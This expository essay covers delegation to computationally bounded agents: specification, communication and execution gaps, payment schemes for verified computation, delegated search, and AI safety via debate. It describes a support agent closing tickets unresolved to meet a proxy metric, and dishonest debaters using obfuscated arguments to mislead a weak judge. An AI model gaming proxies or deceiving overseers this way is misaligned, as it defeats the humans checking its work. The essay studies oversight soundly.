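# Specification and communication failures in delegating tasks to computationally bounded agents

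## Delegation and the three places where it can go wrong

In delegation, one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and bears the result. Either party may be a person, an organisation or a computer program. Shareholders delegate to managers, patients to surgeons, and software teams to AI systems that write code. Economists have mostly studied delegation as a conflict of interest, in which a manager might, for example, spend the owners' money on a large office. But a willing and honest agent can also return the wrong result. The principal may have written down something other than what it wanted, the agent may have interpreted the words differently, or the agent may have understood the task but failed to find the best answer.

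Both parties to a delegation are computationally bounded, meaning that each can perform only a limited amount of computation, so some solutions are out of reach even for someone who knows all the facts. For example, a haulage firm that knows the distance between every pair of its 30 depots has all the information it needs to work out the shortest round trip, but there are more than 10^30 possible trips, far too many to check one by one. Good routing software finds the shortest trip quickly, so the firm buys the computation it lacks from the software's maker.

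People delegate either because the agent can do the task with less time or effort, or because it can do a task they cannot. An accountant does in an afternoon what would take the client a weekend. Routing software finds routes that a dispatcher could not work out, which makes it harder to supervise, because the dispatcher cannot check it by redoing part of the work.

Delegating a task adds overhead. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) include in this overhead negotiation, drawing up the contract, verification and the computation the delegator uses to manage the process. They conclude that there is a complexity floor: for short, routine, low-stakes tasks, the overhead can exceed the task's value, and the delegator does better to carry out the task directly.

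### Agency cost

The standard accounting of these costs comes from the economics of the firm. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service on its behalf and hands over some authority to make decisions. The agency cost of the relationship is a sum of three items:

- monitoring, which is what the principal spends to keep the agent's behaviour in line;
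- bonding, which is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that it will pay compensation if it does;
- residual loss, which is the money value of whatever divergence is left between the agent's decisions and the ones that would have been best for the principal.

A footnote extends monitoring to include budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules, so the hours a principal spends writing instructions also count. Another footnote defines the residual loss as what remains after both sides have chosen their monitoring and bonding optimally. A principal that spends sensibly will therefore accept some loss. If another day of checking costs £500 and would prevent £300 of errors, it is cheaper to accept the errors.

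The cost of outsourcing is broader still and includes everything the principal gives up by delegating: payment, checking, communication and any loss in quality.

In Jensen and Meckling's account, the divergence arises because both parties maximise their own utility. They mention computation only in a footnote, on Herbert Simon's 1955 model of choice, which accounts for the effort of search and computation. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that a residual loss remains. They reason that nobody can write the objective down completely, the agent acts on inputs that the principal never sees, and the principal observes outcomes without the reasoning behind them. Their example is an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly, which closes them unresolved. Incentive pay, the usual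 remedy for a manager who puts their own interests first, cannot influence an agent that has no interests, so the principal has to rely on monitoring and on constraints built into the agent.

### What the principal wants, what it writes, what the agent understands

The ticket example contains two objectives. The intended objective is what the principal wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here, the principal wants customers' problems solved. The specified objective is the one set by the instruction, contract, reward function or test, which here is to close tickets quickly. A third objective, which is easy to overlook, is the agent's reading. This is what the agent takes the specification to mean, and it can differ from both of the others.

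*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the example of a request to "take care of my travel". To act on it, the agent has to decide on standing tasks (watch for trips, book them), limits (a spending cap, no unconfirmed bookings) and priorities (punctuality first), none of which the request states. If the agent puts punctuality first but the principal would rather arrive late than pay for a taxi, the agent will repeat that mistake in every later booking.

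Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind made a similar distinction in 2018. As Analytics India Magazine reported, they distinguished an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). The first two correspond to the intended and specified objectives, but the third depends on both how the agent interprets the task and how competently it performs it. If an assistant books a bad flight, the booking alone does not show whether it misjudged what the traveller wanted or missed the better flight.

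### Splitting the loss

With the three objectives in hand, the loss from a delegated choice divides exactly into three parts. Let V be the value of each option to the principal, under the intended objective. Let a be the best option under the intended objective, b the best under the specified objective, c the best under the agent's reading, and d the option that the agent delivers. The loss is V(a) − V(d). Subtracting and adding V(b) and V(c) changes nothing, so

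V(a) − V(d) = [V(a) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(c)] + [V(c) − V(d)].

The bracket from a to b is the specification gap, the one from b to c is the communication gap, and the one from c to d is the execution gap.

Suppose a manufacturer needs a component and sends an agent to search a long register of suppliers. The written criterion is the lowest price with delivery within ten days. The manufacturer also cares how many parts arrive defective, but the criterion leaves this out. Supplier A charges slightly more than its rivals and ships almost no defective parts. Supplier B is the cheapest that can deliver in ten days. The manufacturer's purchasing rules count calendar days, but the agent assumes working days, so it would accept supplier C, which is cheaper than B but slower. The agent then runs out of time partway through the register and returns supplier D, the cheapest it has found.

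| Supplier | Worth to the manufacturer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | best under the intended objective |
| B | 6 | best under the written criterion |
| C | 4 | best under the agent's reading |
| D | 1 | what the agent returns |

The manufacturer gets 1 of the 10 available, a loss of 9. The specification gap is 10 − 6 = 4, the communication gap is 6 − 4 = 2, and the execution gap is 4 − 1 = 3.

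All three figures, including the one for execution, are measured in the manufacturer's values. By the agent's own criteria, D may be only slightly worse than C, costing a few pence more, but the manufacturer still loses 3. The loss is also measured against the best supplier in the register, which is a demanding standard. A manufacturer that would have found no supplier on its own is better off with D than without an agent if the agent's fee and the other costs total less than 1.

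Theorems about paying an agent to compute a stated function mostly assume that both sides already share and understand the specification. This sets the specification gap and the communication gap to zero and leaves only execution to consider. In the supplier example, this would miss 6 of the 9.

#### When a term is negative

Unlike the other two gaps, the specification gap cannot be negative, because a is by definition the option with the highest V. Suppose that the agent misreads "lowest price" as the lowest cost over the life of the part, including replacements, and that supplier A comes first under this reading. The communication gap is now 6 − 10 = −4. If the agent also searches the whole register, it returns A, and the total loss is 4 − 4 + 0 = 0, because the misreading cancels the effect of the faulty criterion. If the search stops early at D instead, the total is 4 − 4 + 9 = 9. The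 manufacturer then has the same supplier and the same loss as before, but the loss is divided very differently among the three gaps.

Sloppy execution can help in the same way. If an agent looking for C stops early and happens to return B, the execution gap is 4 − 6 = −2, and a more thorough search would have left the manufacturer worse off.

Negative terms occur in practice. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) uses the same add-and-subtract method on simple programs that resolve payment problems in a simulated business. One of its terms compares the program's decisions with those of the best policy that uses no privileged information. This term was negative in 6.9% of episodes, by as much as $1,442.60, because the program sometimes beat the benchmark. Sharma does not call any of the terms a share of the loss. It is sensible to avoid doing so here too, because a claim like "specification accounts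 for 44% of the loss", based on 4 out of 9, is meaningless when another entry is −4.

#### What kind of device this is

The split is an arithmetic identity that holds for any four options, so it is not evidence about why things went wrong, and it does not measure how much a repair would gain. A complete search, with nothing else changed, would recover exactly 3, since the agent would return C. But if the manufacturer only adds defect rates to the criterion, the agent may still run out of time at D, and the loss would still be 9. A better criterion would recover the specification gap of 4 if the agent also understood it and completed the search.

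The boundary between the specification gap and the communication gap also depends on a convention about what the written words mean. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in written research plans, classes a specification as incomplete when a required part is absent, and as ambiguous when a part is present but has several plausible interpretations. The missing defect rate is an omission, so it belongs to the specification gap. "Ten days" is ambiguous, but under the purchasing rules it means calendar days, so the example counts the agent's mistake as a communication gap. Without those rules, someone could fairly argue that the criterion meant working days. Then b would be supplier C, the specification gap would be 6 and the communication gap would be zero. The sum is 6 under either reading, so it is more reliable than the individual gaps when the wording is ambiguous.

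Execution gaps can include losses that are nobody's fault. In Sharma's leading example, the network drops a message, and an agent that acts sensibly on what it can see closes a case it should have kept open. A comparison method that looked only at the agent's own steps attributed $114,383.40 of such losses to the agent across the test episodes. The three-way split has no separate category for lost messages either. It counts the loss as an execution gap because the agent failed to reach the best option under its own reading, so assigning blame requires further investigation.

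Ferreira defines a single agency loss, the value of the best authorised behaviour minus the value of what the agent did. It classifies the sources of this loss under five headings but is more cautious about adding them up, and does not do so, on the grounds that they overlap. This objection is fair when applied to causes. The three gaps add up only because they are defined with the objectives in a fixed order.

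Splits of this kind are common where computation is scarce. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, divides the excess error of a trained predictor into approximation error (the best predictor may lie outside the chosen family), estimation error (the training data are only a sample) and optimisation error (the computation stops early). The paper finds that when computing time is the main constraint, the algorithms that are worst at minimising training error yield the best predictions. Rough optimisation leaves time to process more examples, and there is little point in perfecting the fit to an objective that is itself approximate.

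The nearest precedent in work on delegation is the delegation game, in which several principals each hand control to an agent and the agents then interact. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates an agent's alignment (how close its preferences are to its principal's) from its capability (how well it satisfies its own preferences) and proves that each can vary while the other stays fixed. A self-driving car that takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the beachfront route has an alignment problem, and one that cannot work out the best route has a capability problem. This definition of alignment does not distinguish a wrong instruction from a misunderstood one.

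An agent may also delegate parts of its task to other agents, and each hand-over creates a new specification that the next agent has to interpret. Darapaneni and colleagues model this by assuming that every hand-over loses the same fraction ε of the principal's remaining intent, so the total fraction lost after k hand-overs is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. At ε = 3%, five hand-overs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is illustrative, and the formula assumes that no agent corrects another's mistake, so the model is best taken as a reason to keep chains short rather than as an estimate of actual losses.

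### Limits on each side

A principal with limited computation is limited in what it can write and check. Suppose a component has 30 yes-or-no features, and the worth of each depends on the others. A complete statement of the manufacturer's preferences would need over a billion entries, so the manufacturer writes "lowest price" instead. This is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for the intended one, and here it leaves out something the manufacturer values.

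Checking is limited in the same way, though how much depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues describe mathematical proofs and formally verified code as easy to check, since a machine can do it, and open-ended research as hard, since the principal must either trust the agent or rely on laborious oversight. The manufacturer needs only D's delivery date to check whether D delivers within ten days. But to confirm that no cheaper supplier delivers in that time, it would have to search the register, which is the job it was trying to delegate.

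A computational bound limits what an agent can find, as in the search that stopped at D, and what it can infer. To work out that "ten days" means calendar days at this firm, the agent needs background knowledge and some reasoning about the person who wrote it. A human buyer who has worked there for a year does this without noticing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that AI systems tend to interpret tasks in ways no human employee would, especially where the instruction leaves an assumption unstated, such as that the agent will solve the problem in a conventional way.

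A shortage of computation in the agent can therefore widen the communication gap as well as the execution gap, and a surplus can reduce them. An agent that is good enough at inference might realise that a manufacturer of this kind must care about defects, treat "lowest price" as shorthand and look for supplier A. This gives a communication gap of −4, the same as the lucky misreading, so the figures do not distinguish good judgement from luck.

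## Paying an agent to compute a stated function

If the principal and the agent agree exactly on the task, only the execution gap remains. The principal has to get the agent to do the work and report the result truthfully, using fewer resources than it would need to do the work itself. Theorems from economics and computer science show how to do this, in some cases with a single check.

### Buying a sum with one check

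Azar and Micali, in *Computational principal-agent problems* (2018), study a principal who wants the value of a function f of n inputs. Both sides know f and the probability distribution of the inputs, but at first neither knows the inputs themselves. Learning k of them costs the agent c(k) and the principal γ(k), and each extra input costs the agent no more than it would cost the principal. The inputs might be the results of experiments that the agent can run cheaply, or records that the agent has in a database and an outsider would have to collect from scratch. Once the inputs are known, computing f costs nothing.

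An obvious way to keep the agent honest is a random audit. After the agent reports a value, the principal audits it with probability ε. In an audit, the principal learns every input itself and pays c(n)/ε if the report was right, where c(n) is the agent's cost of doing the work. Without an audit, it pays nothing. If the work costs the agent £200 and ε is 1%, a correct report has a one in a hundred chance of earning £20,000, which covers the agent's cost on average. The principal can reduce the expected amount of checking as far as it likes by choosing a small enough ε.

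Paying by audit works only if the principal can do the whole job itself when an audit comes up. Azar and Micali describe 100 experiments that each take the agent a day and the principal a year. No sensible agent would sign the contract, because the principal would die before finishing the 100-year audit that triggers the payment. The agent could offer its raw data as proof instead, but a data company would then be giving away the product it sells.

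Their first theorem shows how to avoid the full audit for separable functions, which are sums of terms that each depend on one input. If the terms are bounded, the principal needs to learn only one input. The method uses a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating their true beliefs. Under Brier's rule, the version used here, a forecaster who gave probability p to the actual outcome receives 2p − [p² + (1 − p)²] + 1.

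Suppose a principal wants an agent to compute f, the sum of four inputs. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, so f is 2.0. The agent reports a number z. The principal then picks one of the inputs at random, learns its value, and draws a bit that is 1 with probability equal to that value. Averaged over the four possible picks, the probability of a 1 is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5, or f/4. The principal therefore treats z/4 as the agent's forecast of the probability that the bit is 1, and pays by Brier's rule.

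| Report | Forecast | Pay if the bit is 1 | Pay if the bit is 0 | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.595 | 1.395 | 1.495 |
| 3.0 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 1.375 |

In general, an agent whose forecast is off by d loses 2d² in expected payment. (The inputs here already lie between 0 and 1. The proof first shifts and rescales terms that do not.) The principal never finds out whether the report was correct, because the one input and one random bit it has seen are compatible with many different sums. It relies entirely on the agent's wish to earn more.

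#### Why the reward has to be larger

So far the agent has a reason to report the sum once it knows it, but perhaps not a reason to find it out. Suppose the rewards are in pounds, each input costs the agent £0.05 to learn, and the inputs are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that learns nothing can report the average sum, 2.0, and expect £1.50. An agent that learns all four inputs can adapt its report to them and expect about £1.54, but learning them costs £0.20, which leaves it with about £1.34, less than it would expect from guessing.

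The principal therefore multiplies every reward by a constant κ. In this example, each input the agent learns adds 1/96 to its expected reward before scaling, so learning is worthwhile once κ/96 exceeds 0.05, that is, once κ exceeds 4.8. Azar and Micali prove that a large enough κ always exists. How large it must be depends on the distribution and not on the actual inputs, so the principal can calculate it in advance without learning any inputs. This is why the model needs both sides to know the distribution.

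At κ = 5, the principal expects to pay about £7.71 for work that costs £0.20. It can recover the excess by charging the agent a fixed fee of about £7.51 to take part, but then the agent must be able to bear losses. With the four inputs above, an agent that did everything right would receive £7.50, which is less than the fee even before counting the cost of the work. If the agent has limited liability, so that the principal can never collect money from it, the agent keeps the excess, and the principal greatly overpays for the work even though it needs only one easy check.

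### Functions that do not split into parts

The method fails for a function as simple as the product of the inputs. Suppose there are two inputs, each 1 or −1, and the principal checks only one of them. The product is 1 for the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for the pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each possible observation (first input 1, first input −1, second input 1, second input −1) occurs exactly once among the pairs whose product is 1, and exactly once among the pairs whose product is −1. So whatever the principal pays for the answer "1", the total over the pairs where that answer is right equals the total over the pairs where it is wrong. The same is true of the answer "−1". Right answers therefore earn the same in total as wrong ones, but they would have to earn more for honesty to be the agent's best choice in every case.

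Azar and Micali extend this argument to n inputs. Flipping the sign of any one input flips the sign of the product, and a principal that checks only the other inputs cannot detect the change. A contract in which the agent only reports a number and receives a payment therefore cannot guarantee the exact product unless the principal learns all n inputs, in which case it doesn't need the agent.

A second round of questions solves most of the problem. By a theorem of Kolmogorov's, every continuous function of n inputs is a sum of 2n + 1 terms, each of which is a one-variable function applied to an inner sum over the inputs. The principal can therefore use the method for sums twice:

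1. The agent reports a value z for the whole function.
2. The principal picks one of the 2n + 1 terms at random and asks for the inner sum in that term.
3. The agent reports the inner sum.
4. The principal picks one input at random, learns it, and uses it to score the inner sum. It uses the reported inner sum to score z.

The agent might now lie about the inner sum to make its first answer look better. To discourage this, the principal puts a much larger weight on the reward for the inner sum. Small lies can still benefit the agent, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the error, so the guarantee is only approximate. For any ε > 0 the principal chooses, there is a contract under which the agent reports a value within ε of the true one, and the principal still learns only one input. The stakes can be large, because the weight in the proof grows roughly with the cube of the number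 of inputs. Other things equal, ten times as many inputs means a weight about a thousand times larger. The model also leaves out the work of finding Kolmogorov's decomposition, because it doesn't count computation on known quantities.

The fourth theorem shows, again with the product, that one round is not enough even for an approximate answer when the contract's reward is concave in the report, which means that a graph of the reward never bends upwards. Brier's rule has this property. The proof does not rule out a one-round contract with a non-concave reward.

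### When the computation itself is the hard part

In many delegated tasks, the principal can freely obtain the inputs but lacks the computing power to work out the answer. The haulage firm in the previous section, for example, knows every distance but not the shortest trip. Azar and Micali (2012) had already treated this case in *Rational Proofs*. Their agent has unlimited computing power, while their principal is limited to polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

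Their main example is counting how many of the 2ⁿ possible assignments to a logical formula's n true-or-false variables make the formula true. The principal asks the agent for this count, y, then tries one random assignment and pays by Brier's rule as though the agent had forecast a probability of y/2ⁿ that it would make the formula true. The agent earns the most on average by reporting the exact count. The method extends to every problem in #P, the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions where each solution is easy to check, and the agent sends only its answer. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a conventional one-message proof, which must convince a principal that suspects the agent of cheating, cannot cover all of #P.

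The result changes if the agent is bounded too. Azar and Micali credit Guo and colleagues with the corresponding result for an agent limited to polynomial time and a principal with too little time to read the whole input. The problems such a principal can delegate are those in P, the class solvable in polynomial time.

The counting scheme pays almost as much for a nearly right answer as for a right one. A count that is off by one changes the forecast by 1/2ⁿ, which reduces the expected reward by 2/4ⁿ. With 20 variables and rewards in units of £1 million, that is about two millionths of a pound. The agent can also sample random assignments, as the principal does. If it tries 1,000 of them and reports the proportion that succeed, multiplied by 2ⁿ, its expected loss is at most 0.0005 on a reward of at least 1.5. Finding the exact count might take years, so a principal that needs it will probably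 get an estimate instead and pay almost as much.

Later work makes the size of this penalty a design goal. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) defines a protocol with a total budget of 1 as having a utility gap of u if an agent that gives the wrong answer loses more than 1/u. A smaller gap therefore means a larger penalty. The penalty also scales with the budget. If u is one million, a principal with a budget of £1 million can make a wrong answer cost the agent £1, which may or may not cover the cost of the computation. For the counting scheme, u is of the order of 4ⁿ, so no realistic budget would make the penalty large enough.

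Chen and colleagues construct protocols whose utility gap grows only polynomially or logarithmically with the size of the problem, or stays constant. The strongest need one round and a principal with very little memory, and they cover many optimisation problems like the haulage firm's. However, Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, prove that for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, a short rational proof cannot have a noticeable difference in reward between honest and dishonest agents. They get round this with cryptography that an agent with limited computation cannot break, so here the agent's limits help the principal. They also give the first such scheme for problems in P that is practical on ordinary hardware.

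### Two agents and a referee

Rational proofs mostly leave the agent's computing costs out of the payment calculation. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) includes these costs and replaces the scoring rule with a second agent. The principal gives both agents the same program. Each runs it and privately returns the output, the running time and a fingerprint of the entire computation. The fingerprint is the top value of a Merkle tree, in which every node is a hash (a short code that is practically impossible to forge) of the two nodes below it.

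If the two reports match, the principal pays each agent its computing cost plus a small bonus b. If they differ, the principal asks both agents for values further down the tree, follows the disagreement to the first place where the computations diverge, and redoes a single step itself. For a program that runs for a billion steps on a million memory cells, the path down the tree has about 50 levels. An agent that passes this check receives a large reward, and an agent that fails receives nothing.

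The agents could agree to skip the work and submit the same invented answer. Let C be the most that honest computing and arbitration could cost an agent. If they collude, each earns at most C + b. But the reward for winning an arbitration is 2C + 2b, so an agent can earn more by secretly running the program and exposing the other, which leaves it at least C + 2b after its costs. Kong and colleagues show that with suitable parameters, honest computation by both agents is the only equilibrium. This no longer holds if the agents can make a binding agreement to share the money afterwards.

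In equilibrium the principal only has to compare two reports. The agents do the extra work, which multiplies the amount of computation by about log S, where S is the amount of memory the program uses, because each step changes a small region of memory and the agent has to recompute every hash on the path above it. With a million cells, that means about 20 hashes per step. The principal pays both agents for this work, but if it has many programs to run, it can send most of them to only one agent and save nearly half. Debate between AI systems, covered in the next section, has a similar structure, in which two capable agents narrow their disagreement to one small step for a weaker judge to check.

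### Searching without payment

Some principals cannot adjust what they pay. A regulator, for example, can approve or reject a proposed merger but cannot pay the companies more for a better one. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) ask how much such a principal loses. The agent examines n candidates, each with a value x to the principal and a possibly unrelated value y to the agent, and proposes one. The principal sees only that candidate and can influence the agent's choice only by announcing in advance what it will accept.

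They find that a simple threshold on x secures half of what the principal could expect from examining all n candidates and choosing the best. The principal needs to know n and the distribution of x, but nothing about y. The reason is easiest to see with a threshold θ that at least one candidate reaches with probability one half. Let E be the sum, over all candidates, of the expected amount by which each exceeds θ (counting zero if it falls short). The best candidate is worth at most θ + E on average. Under delegation, the principal receives at least θ whenever some candidate qualifies, which contributes θ/2. It also receives a candidate's full excess whenever no other candidate qualifies, since the agent then has nothing else to propose. For each candidate, the probability that no other qualifies is at least one half, so the excesses contribute at least E/2. The total is at least half of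 θ + E, even if the agent always proposes the worst qualifying candidate.

The principal is guaranteed half the ideal value in the worst case, and it does better in many others. Suppose there are two candidates, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. A principal that could see both would expect 0.667. If it delegates to an agent that always prefers the worse candidate, it expects 0.333 when it accepts any proposal and 0.542, or 81% of the ideal, when it accepts only candidates worth at least 0.5. Kleinberg and Kleinberg raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, when the principal's value x and the agent's value y are independent and no single value has positive probability. If the principal can also see y for the proposed candidate, it can require a higher x when y is high, which guarantees 74.5% when x and y are independent.

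These figures depend on what the principal knows. In *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a reading list, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note that with one agent and no knowledge of the distribution, no rule guarantees any fixed fraction of the ideal. The same is true if the principal cannot verify the value of what the agent proposes. If it can verify the value at a cost, it still cannot attain the ideal, but *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), by Hajiaghayi, Krysta, Mahdavi and Shin, gives a rule that comes within a factor of three of a more modest benchmark when delegation is free. With several agents who have similar sets of candidates, the fraction of the ideal that the principal keeps approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

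#### When each inspection costs money

In the basic model, the agent examines n candidates whatever the rules are. *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) studies an agent that chooses which candidates to inspect, where each inspection has a cost. Its running example is a firm that uses a recruitment agency, which has to interview candidates to find out how good they are.

If both sides bear the cost of every inspection, delegation can go very badly. Suppose the agency expects to gain 1 from an interview that costs it slightly less than 1. If the firm rejects candidates who are useless to it, the agency's expected gain falls below the cost, so the agency interviews nobody. If the firm accepts them, it mostly hires people it does not want. In the worst cases, the fraction of value that the firm keeps shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

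The firm does better if it can decide how to split the cost of each interview. It calculates how much the agency expects to gain from interviewing a candidate, allowing for the chance that the firm will refuse, and charges the agency that amount, up to the full cost. If the agency pays only part of the cost, it breaks even on the interview and has no reason to skip one that the firm wants. If it pays the full cost, extra interviews cost the firm nothing. Bechtel and colleagues show that this preserves a constant fraction of the value, at least one eighth for matroids, a family of selection rules that includes hiring one person or the best few.

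But to set the split, the firm has to know the distribution of the agency's gains. Without that knowledge, the fraction kept in some cases falls in proportion to 1/n^(1/4) or faster, where n is the number of candidates, so having sixteen times as many candidates at least halves it. In the basic model, the threshold works however little the principal knows about the agent's preferences, but once the agent decides how hard to search, the principal has to know those preferences as well as its own.

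### Paying for the wrong function

In all of these results, the principal has correctly stated a function, program or measure of value. As an example of a misstated function, suppose the four inputs above measure the effectiveness of four drug compounds from one family. The principal will develop only the best compound, so it wants the maximum, 0.9, but it has written "sum" in the contract.

An agent that learns the inputs and reports the sum, 2.0, earns 1.5 in expectation, as before. An agent that guesses what the principal wants and reports 0.9 earns about 1.35. The scaling that made learning worthwhile also multiplies this penalty by five, so the agent loses more by being helpful when incentives are stronger. The principal cannot detect its mistake from the payments, because they follow the same pattern whether or not it wanted the sum.

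Now suppose a second family has four compounds that each score 0.6. Its sum is 2.4, so the principal picks it over the first family and gets a compound worth 0.6 instead of one worth 0.9. The agent made no error in either report. In the earlier split, the execution and communication gaps are zero and the specification gap is 0.3.

A principal that looked closely might realise that 2.0 cannot be the largest of four numbers below 1. But if it had asked for the average, the reports would have been 0.5 and 0.6, and neither would have looked odd. The correct contract is also harder to run. The maximum is not separable, so the one-check theorem does not apply, and the principal would need something like the two-round contract, which has much higher stakes. A principal with little computation therefore has a reason to ask for sums and averages even when it wants something else.

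The other schemes have the same weakness. In the counting scheme, a principal that writes down the wrong formula pays for that formula's exact count. If the manufacturer in the supplier example sets its threshold by price alone, the search theorem guarantees half of the best available saving on price but nothing about defects. If a program contains a bug, two honest agents that run it will return the same wrong answer with the same fingerprint, and the principal will pay them both.

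## Checking the work of a stronger agent

Payment schemes such as rational proofs keep an agent honest only if it wants the money. A principal that knows nothing about the agent's motives needs a check that works even if the agent is trying to mislead it. An interactive proof is such a check. A strong prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

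Suppose someone who cannot tell two teas apart wants to check a friend's claim that they taste different. They pour one at random, out of the friend's sight, ask which it is, and repeat this 20 times. If the teas taste the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million. The person pouring can therefore become convinced that the teas differ without being able to taste the difference.

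Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier limited to polynomial time can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. But the verifier needs an exact description of the computation, and many delegated tasks include steps that only a person can judge, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Theorists model the person as an oracle, which gives answers but no explanation of them.

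Shamir's theorem fails once the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the intuition behind a more general impossibility result. If a conclusion depends on all of 10,000 human judgments being right, a verifier facing a single prover has to check all 10,000.

### A debate, step by step

Adding a second prover avoids this obstacle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors.

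One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are really 6. In each round she has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

| Round | Alice's claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
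| 3 | 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Bob would have had a false half to pick in every round however Alice split her counts, because two correct halves cannot add up to a wrong total. If she had started with 6, she could have told the truth in every round, and Bob could not have won. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate takes 20 rounds, and the judge checks 20 additions and one number.

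Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debates of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE before a judge limited to polynomial time. Unlike Shamir's result, theirs still holds when the computation consults an oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge need not read the whole exchange. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. For a calculation with a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 for the location and 3 for the values there.

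Whether debate works with real judges depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest agent took turns choosing the pixels, it picked the honest agent's label on 88.9% of images, even though the dishonest agent could use whichever false label worked best.

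### When the debaters are bounded too

To win the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he must be able to count primes himself. He can do this under the PSPACE theorem, which assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real agents are bounded, and a dishonest agent can exploit that.

Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not find the factors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false, but Bob cannot tell which, so he has a one in ten chance of picking the false one. If he picks correctly,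 Alice divides that range into ten again.

Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments. Alice does not know where the flaw is either, so she can produce her argument with very little effort. In this example the judge could run the quick test and ignore the debate, but there is usually no such test for a long legal or engineering argument.

#### Writing everything out

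One remedy is to make Alice write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces a form of debate in which all parties start with the same instructions. Alice carries them out and records every step, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by going through the steps himself, which takes about as long as the task took Alice. The honest debater therefore wins with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the task.

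But this only works if the argument can take a form that a person with enough time could check line by line. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to explain how and why every part works.

Human judges also disagree, so a second version of the protocol has Alice predict how they will vote. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because she expects three quarters of raters to find it flawed. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if their votes come close enough to her prediction. The number of ratings grows with the square of K, which measures how far a small shift in human answers can move the final result. Even a "constant" number of judgments can be large. With its published constants, the protocol requires about 20 million ratings when K = 1.

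#### Estimating instead of locating

Prover-estimator debate lets Alice keep most of her argument unwritten, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out the moves as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states a probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
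3. Bob states how likely each combination of answers to the subclaims is.
4. If these figures imply a different probability for the claim than Bob gave before, Alice gains if she named the direction of his error correctly and loses if she got it wrong.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2. At the last subclaim, a human judgment replaces Bob's new figures.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that the number is almost certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice can earn much only by picking a range where he is badly wrong, but she does not know which one that is. On most ranges he is off by only 0.1.

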